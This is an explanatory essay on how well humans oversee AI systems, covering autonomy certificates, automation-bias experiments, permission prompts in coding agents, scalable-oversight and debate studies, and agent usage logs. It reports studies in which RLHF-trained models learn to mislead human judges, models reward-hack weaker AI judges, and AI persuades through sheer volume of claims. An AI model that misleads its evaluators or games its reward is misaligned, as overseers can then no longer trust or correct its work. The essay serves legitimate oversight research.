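Feng and colleagues have a better defence, which is that a developer can choose an agent's level separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before each action, and a feeble one can run unattended, as a background calculation program does. If the level is a choice, a company can state it, a customer can demand it and an outsider can test it. They can't do the same with understanding. A level is like a speed limit, which police can enforce even though a driver can obey it and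 still be reckless.

To enforce the levels, they propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body, along with a written argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body could be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, and it would test that claim privately before issuing the certificate. Giving the agent a new tool or using it in a new setting would void the certificate until the developer renewed it.

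The framework's suggested test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, so it mixes in capability, which the framework set out to keep separate. An evaluator first runs the agent without human help and rates it L5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise the evaluator adds help, starting with approvals and rejections, until the agent succeeds, and sets the level by the help it needed. An agent that never asks anybody anything and often fails would therefore miss the L5 rating, although nobody controls it. A certifier could better measure human control by giving the agent chances to take consequential actions and counting how often it stops to ask.

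Feng and colleagues also note that an L4 agent that needs only one approval to start earning money on its own is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none. Certificates would therefore need a rule about the approval as well as the level. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a similar rule in its design standard for automated systems, which requires that users have an active role through relevant and meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. Inspectors would find this harder to verify than a level, since a company could give its staff tasks that keep them busy without letting them decide anything.

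Johnson and colleagues propose a more precise alternative, which lists what the human and the computer need from each other at each step. To approve an action, for instance, the human needs the reasoning behind it and the computer's degree of confidence. For the refund job, such a list could have included all the rules that the agent chose without instructions, and an auditor could check whether the operator received them.

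Levels are most informative when applied to one step at a time, as they were in 1978. Even then, they give better evidence that a human didn't make a decision than that she did. The refund rule was at level 9, which is good evidence that the developer didn't decide it, unless her earlier instructions had already settled it. The release was at level 5, which shows only that she could have decided whether to go ahead.

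Enforcement has a similar limit. The program around an AI model can reliably block certain kinds of action, such as deleting files or sending money, until a human agrees. A fixed list of such actions is safer than the agent's own sense of what is consequential, since cues about potential damage had only a weak effect in the tests of coding agents with vague instructions. But writing the refund rule was an ordinary file edit, and a list that caught it would also have caught thousands of harmless edits.

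## Experiments on people who accept or reject an AI's output

The right to reject an AI's output matters only if people notice when they should use it. The most direct way to test this is to mix wrong outputs in with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

Suppose Anna and Ben each review 100 changes proposed by an AI tool, including five faulty ones planted by an experimenter, and each approves 95. Anna rejects exactly the five faulty changes, while Ben rejects five good ones at random and approves every faulty one. The planted faults show that Anna was checking the changes and Ben was mostly agreeing with the tool, even though their approval rates are identical.

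Counting the faults a reviewer catches isn't enough, because a reviewer who refuses every change would catch them all. The experimenter also has to count the good changes refused. A comparison group has to work without the tool, too, because some people would have made the same mistakes unaided. Few of the best-known studies include all of this, so their headline figures are easy to misread.

### Gauges and mammograms

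In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment of this kind. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that they could always rely on the gauges and the map.

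*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 100 events, in which some students had an aid and others did not. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Psychologists call overlooking an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed the wrong instruction on an average of 3.92 of the other six events (65%), although the correct reading was on the screen in front of them.

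The students who had the aid underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the students without it, so an airline that looked only at the average would install the aid.

When Skitka ran the task with two-person crews, the crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

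Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They hadn't applied a rule they knew, which is a reason for caution about people's accounts of how they check a computer's output.

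In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
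|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measures how doctors respond to what they think is an algorithm's advice, not how any real product performs. Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the table doesn't show how they would have done without them.

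The middle column shows that radiologists departed from a correct suggestion about one time in five. With 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the rates in the table imply that the inexperienced group rated about 62% of the images correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The study is famous for showing excessive trust, and it does show that, but trusting the system less on average would probably have made the inexperienced group less accurate. To improve, they needed to distrust it specifically on the images it got wrong.

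### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, updated the design with a chatbot that people could consult or ignore. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. Participants answered seven questions of a type that people often get wrong in the same way. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

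The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one. In the third, which tested the effects of money and feedback, everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed question.

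| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, an instruction hidden from the participants changed their accuracy by about 40 percentage points. If the decision-maker is the person whose choice changes the outcome, whoever wrote the instruction decided at least two in five answers, although each participant had the final say over what to type.

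News reports gave two different figures for how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gave 80%, and Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, gave 73.2%. Both figures come from the paper and count only the questions on which a participant chose to open the chat and the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer on 79.8% of those questions. The 73.2% figure pools all the experiments, including the conditions with a time limit and with money. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of the questions, and rejected it but were still wrong on the remaining 7.1%.

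The figure is much lower as a share of all questions. People in the first experiment opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to be wrong, so they consulted it and accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of those questions. That still overstates the chatbot's effect, because the planted answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided, and the group without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy, about 14 points, is a cleaner measure. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 points and a right one raised it by about 46.

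The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, but their accuracy across right and wrong advice was only about five points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, but people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had copied a mistake.

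In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the rest had unlimited time. On the question without a chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit did not measurably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad when deciding whether to follow it. Some of the lost accuracy came from people who ran out of time, because unanswered questions counted as wrong.

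Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer.

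But the table shows that paid participants lost more points than unpaid ones when the chatbot was set to be wrong. They scored 64.2% without the chatbot and 45.5% with the wrong one, a loss of about 19 points, compared with about 12 for unpaid participants. The comparison is rough because each person had only one question without the chatbot, but it suggests that bad advice still did a lot of damage to people who were trying hard. They were better at resisting it, but they also had more correct answers of their own to lose. The experiment also gave immediate feedback, which the developer at the shop doesn't get.

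### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person uses the tool as part of their own reasoning, such as using a calculator for the arithmetic in a tax return. In the Wharton Executive Education article *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as the moment when a person "adopts that decision as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

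If that describes what participants were doing, they had stopped being the effective decision-makers. But the experiments can't show whether it does, because a case counts as surrender whenever someone opened the chat, saw a wrong answer and gave that answer. One participant might have pasted in the answer without reading the question. Another might have worked through the explanation and found it convincing. A third might have reasoned that chatbots are usually good at puzzles like this and knowingly accepted the risk. Only the first clearly fits Nave's description, and the third decided to defer in a way that many philosophers would defend.

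Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Their participants had some reason to defer, since they got fewer than half of the questions right alone and nobody had told them that this chatbot was wrong about half the time. They knew chatbots from ordinary life, where popular products rarely have secret instructions to mislead their users.

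Some participants resisted the AI's wrong answers better than others, which is the strongest evidence that accepting them was worse than a reasonable bet. Those who reported more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often. If accepting the answers had been the best anyone could do, reasoning ability shouldn't have made much difference.

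### One dangerous command

Permission prompts in coding agents are a simpler test, because the user only has to notice that a command would do damage, not work out an answer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes this coding agent, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research firm running the study recorded whether the tester approved it.

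Every tester was in the loop, but only 143, or 13.6%, blocked the command, and about six in seven approved it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result to support the launch of "auto mode" as the default for most individual and team customers. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous, so the user sees far fewer prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had let through, so on these figures the human added about half a percentage point to what the classifier caught alone.

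The company that ran this comparison had a reason to want human review to look bad, and its testers were poor stand-ins for its customers because they weren't working in their own code. A developer who could lose her own database has more reason to read the prompt than someone paid to finish a session in a test environment, where wiping a disk may not matter to anybody. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to know how far these effects cancel out, but I expect the missing stakes to matter more.

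Boredom is a plausible explanation for the decline from 17% to 5% over a session, and it fits with Anthropic's report that its customers approve 97% of prompts in real use. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The experiment doesn't rule out that those who got through more than 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start.

Finally, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Auto mode can't be that strict, since nobody could work with it, but without the number we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from better judgment and how much from greater caution. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very low, and it would be reassuring only if much of it were due to the lack of real stakes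 in the experiment.

### Doctors, and people and AI together

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, inexperienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better when they could see a model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists didn't improve. The benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI recommendations than when given none. According to the review, explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

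A trial in real consultations found less influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier trained to tell them apart did no better than chance, and the paper presents this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. That seems too strong. If the chatbot and the doctors usually agree, the two sets of notes will look alike whether or not anyone copied, and the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, which could have revealed copying.

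Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians with access to the model remained the effective decision-makers, but they would have scored higher by deferring to it.

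The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing among options, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

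These results suggest that people who are better than the tool at a task often use it well, presumably because they can tell when it's wrong, while people who are worse than the tool tend to take some of its advice and ignore the rest without knowing which parts to ignore. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a chatbot, so they provide little direct evidence about current systems. But AI has improved since then and people haven't, so there are now more tasks where the AI is better than the person, and in the experiments adding a person to such tasks did harm.

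### When following is sound

Suppose someone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right by herself and can ask an adviser. If she always follows the adviser, she makes exactly the adviser's errors. If she always knew when to follow the adviser, she would be wrong only when both of them were wrong. The last column assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| Adviser is right | Errors in 100 if she always follows | Compared with her own 30 errors | Errors if she always knew whom to believe |
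|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50 | 20 more | 15 |
| 90% of the time | 10 | 20 fewer | 3 |
| 99% of the time | 1 | 29 fewer | 0.3 |

If she blindly follows the 50% adviser, she makes more errors than she would alone. Following the 90% adviser removes two thirds of her errors, and perfect judgment about when to follow it would prevent another seven per 100 questions. With the 99% adviser, perfect judgment would prevent less than one more error per 100 questions. If she always followed this adviser, she would catch none of the errors an experimenter planted in its output. The experimenter might conclude that she had automation bias, even though always following was nearly the best policy available to her.

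Most people's judgment is far from perfect, so someone reviewing an AI's answers will probably reject some right ones. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, her rejections help only if she is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 50% of the time, she only has to be more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. At 90% she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

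Planted errors make it possible to measure this ratio. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. Rejecting answers at that ratio pays only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time. With money and feedback the ratio was about 5.4, and the threshold rises to about 84%. An ordinary chatbot almost certainly does better than that on puzzles of this kind, so outside the laboratory the same habits would have lost these people more correct answers than they saved. (They would probably reject fewer answers from a better chatbot, which would reduce the loss.)

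A low rate of catching the AI's errors is evidence of bias only if the person had a better option than following it. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always right and could have checked at a glance. The best defense of their errors is that the joystick kept them busy. Shaw and Nave's participants had only their own reasoning, which was wrong more often than not. The developer had neither gauges nor an answer of her own, so whether it was sound for her to follow the agent depends on how often it had been right.

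The calculation also changes when some errors do much more damage than others, as with permission prompts. Suppose that one command in a thousand would cause damage that takes 80 hours to repair, and that reading a prompt takes 20 seconds. Reading all thousand takes about five and a half hours. A developer who catches every dangerous command saves 80 hours of repairs. If she catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers overall, she saves about eleven hours on average, which is still more than the reading takes. If she catches 5%, like the testers who had seen more than 50 prompts, she saves only four hours. She would then lose less time by approving every command without reading it, and the log would show human approval either way.

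## Experiments on judging work beyond the judge's competence

Anthropic's testers could have caught the dangerous command by reading it. When the work is harder, a careful person can read all of it and still accept a mistake. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. It is awkward to study because an experimenter has to know the right answer to count how often a judge is fooled, which means the work isn't beyond everyone's competence.

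Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing judges who know less than they do. In one common design, the judge answers questions about a story that only the AI has read. Other experiments give people the whole text but only a few minutes, or ask them about technology they have never studied. The experimenter then measures the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right.

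Some early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on hard tasks than either the assistant alone or people working without it. But an assistant that merely makes mistakes is easier to handle than one that training has made convincing.

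### When training rewards approval

Companies have often trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and engineers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts will be rated highly. If the raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training does not teach the model to avoid it.

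In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

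| Task | What the training rewarded | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human verdicts on answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. The models were correct hardly more often after training, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row's experiment, the judges misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

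Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the faulty programs passed those tests. Training had also made the model's code harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full official set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official set, but the student saw it fail immediately.

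Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote the reward rule after watching how students test programs, and so partly built in the weakness that the model exploited. The judges might also have done much better with more time, since the official answers to the reading questions came from panels of three to five people with no time limit.

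The models in that experiment were tiny by current standards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a far stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition-style mathematics. A weaker AI model judged its solutions and supplied the reward. During training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, and this happened sooner with a weaker judge. The judges were all AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been fooled. But the researchers noticed the decline only because they had an answer key. A company training a model to summarise long documents would have no answer key and would see only the rising approval.

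### Two advisers who disagree

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Each system gains by exposing the other's errors, and the researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. The developer at the online shop would have struggled to find the refund rule in twelve thousand lines. A second system rewarded for finding faults might have quoted the few lines that pay the smaller sum, and she could have judged those in a minute.

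Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both with judges who couldn't read the story under discussion. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a lone adviser. Lone advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When AI did the arguing, debate gave no advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a lone adviser. The AI debaters quoted the story much less than people did, and as lone advisers they were bad at defending wrong answers.

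Debate among AI systems did better a year later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), which again hid the text from the judge. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in a 2024 experiment agreed more often with stronger lone advisers and became less accurate as a result.

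*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weak AI models as stand-ins for human judges and added tasks in mathematics, code, logic and images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the lone adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. The more important comparison is with a judge who answers alone. When the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate did not consistently improve on the judge's own answers, and it sometimes made them worse.

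The best early results came from judges who lacked information that an honest debater could quote. Many real judges lack expertise instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this second case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and claims about ten little-known technologies. They selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

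| Experiment with human judges | What the judge lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% (lone adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The story | 80% (lone adviser) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% (unaided) | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 41% (before the debate) | 58% |

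The 16-point gain in the last row is statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit of debate. Judges who became confused and started guessing would also have risen from 41% to 50% accuracy. Only the last eight points are evidence of insight, and with roughly 90 judges, a gain that small could be luck. A second group, who read debates before discussing them with each other, went from 52% to 63%, so the effect is probably real but modest. The discussion afterwards added nothing. Judges who heard a lone adviser went from 51% to 49% and became more confident.

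Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate but every method's rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. The weakest AI judges did about 6% better than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

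Debate has had more success for training models. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key, and it stayed near its peak for much longer. This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time, even when the solution was correct, because the judge favoured long arguments.

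### Persuasion by volume

People have a similar weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI told to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had weeks of notice and about eight hours of paid preparation.

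The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than the elite debaters. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points. In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

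When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between groups, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

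Changing someone's mind about a policy differs from making them accept an error. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. This fading matters less for an operator, because an approval takes a moment and the code goes live the same night. A coding agent has no instructions to persuade anybody, but Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can teach a model to be convincing without them. An agent's summary can also be any length.

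### When the tool's account is the only evidence

An operator who sees only the tool's own report is in the position of the judge with a lone adviser. She is better off in one way, because experimenters make the lone adviser wrong half the time, while a good coding agent is wrong much less often.

Suppose an agent's work is sound 95 times in 100, but its summaries read equally well whether or not the work is sound. An operator who relies on the summaries approves all 100 jobs. If the next version is sound only 80 times in 100 and its summaries read just as well, she approves all 100 again. Reading the summaries does nothing to reduce the number of faults that reach customers, which depends entirely on the agent. Any good reason to trust the agent has to come from elsewhere, such as its track record.

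### Two papers that didn't fool anyone

In one recent case, people confidently judged long, technical work by an AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and asked it to write a paper of conference standard. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

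The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the graders scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no working signal existed. The grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other paper rested on data that looked hand-picked. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

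Several unusual conditions made this judgment possible. The graders had spent months on the same questions as the agents, so they knew which experiments would settle them and which shortcuts were tempting. The answers weren't yet published, so the agents couldn't copy them. Grading took days. The researchers also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and much of what the graders objected to was visible in the papers themselves.

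Ordinary expert review is much less reliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Those reviewers also know the field, but they have only a few hours and no answer of their own to compare with. AI reviewers raised many of the human graders' objections to the agents' papers but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

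The case is limited evidence of the graders' accuracy. Both papers were poor, so a grader who rejected everything would have scored just as well. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The exercise did not test whether they would catch one subtle error in a polished paper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, and a better agent would make it a harder test of the graders.

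### Skill, time and independent evidence

Skill makes a large difference when the judge has access to the facts. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the two best were right in all 36 of the debates they judged. Someone with the group's average accuracy of 84% would get 36 in a row right about once in 500 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the programming students, who knew Python well, still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs.

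The effect of time is harder to determine, because none of these experiments gave similar judges different amounts of it. The reading panels without a time limit and the days of grading both suggest that time matters a great deal. It probably matters less for someone who can study only the tool's own account, since another hour spent on a persuasive summary gives her no new facts.

Independent evidence seems to matter most. Human judges gained 28 points from debates that quoted a text they couldn't see, and far less from arguments about subjects they didn't understand. The evidence also has to be independent of what the tool was trained to satisfy. The students had their own test results, but the model had learned to pass simple tests, and the full official sets averaged 34 tests per problem. If the developer had run last month's refund requests through the new code and compared the payments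 with the old software's, she might have found the refund rule within an hour, without reading the twelve thousand lines.

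## Usage records of AI agents and the people who direct them

A company that runs a coding agent can log when users approve an action, when they interrupt, and how long the agent works between messages. These logs can sometimes show that a person did not judge an output, but they cannot show that she did. If a developer approves twelve thousand lines of refund code forty seconds after the agent finishes, she has not read them. After a two-hour gap, she may have spent the time reading the code or doing something else.

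The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in people letting its agent, Claude Code, run. For privacy reasons, its researchers can't read the sessions, so they have Claude classify them. Many of the percentages therefore depend on how a model classified what people and a similar model did together.

### Longer turns and fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long an agent works in each turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were trusting the agent with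 more, in addition to using better models. The cut-off fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

So the amount of work delegated grew quickly for about one turn in a thousand and hardly at all for most of the others. Minutes are also a rough measure of that amount, because a faster model writes more code in the same time.

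Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how users supervise agents rather than a loss of supervision, although a user who has switched off the prompts may be away from her desk. A newcomer who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, roughly as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee.

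But the two averages support that interpretation only if the people who switch off the prompts are also the people who interrupt. If 40% of experienced users' sessions run without prompts and are never interrupted, and users interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall rate is still 9%. Users with 750 sessions also differ from newcomers in more than experience, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

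Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. That may be enough for a good agent on 45-second jobs, but the logs can't show how many other turns needed correcting.

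The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These questions require the operator to form a view, so they probably do more to keep her deciding than many permission prompts would. But the agent chooses which questions to ask. The developer's agent could have asked what to do about two refund requests for one order, but it either didn't recognize the question or settled it alone.

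Anthropic also studied businesses that build their own agents on its models. It could see some form of human involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index reported that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Together, these findings suggest that people supervise agents least on the work where agents fail most. Some of these businesses may check results later, in systems that Anthropic can't see, so the true gap in supervision could be smaller. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

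### Permissions and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggested that many users do so by reflex. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real.

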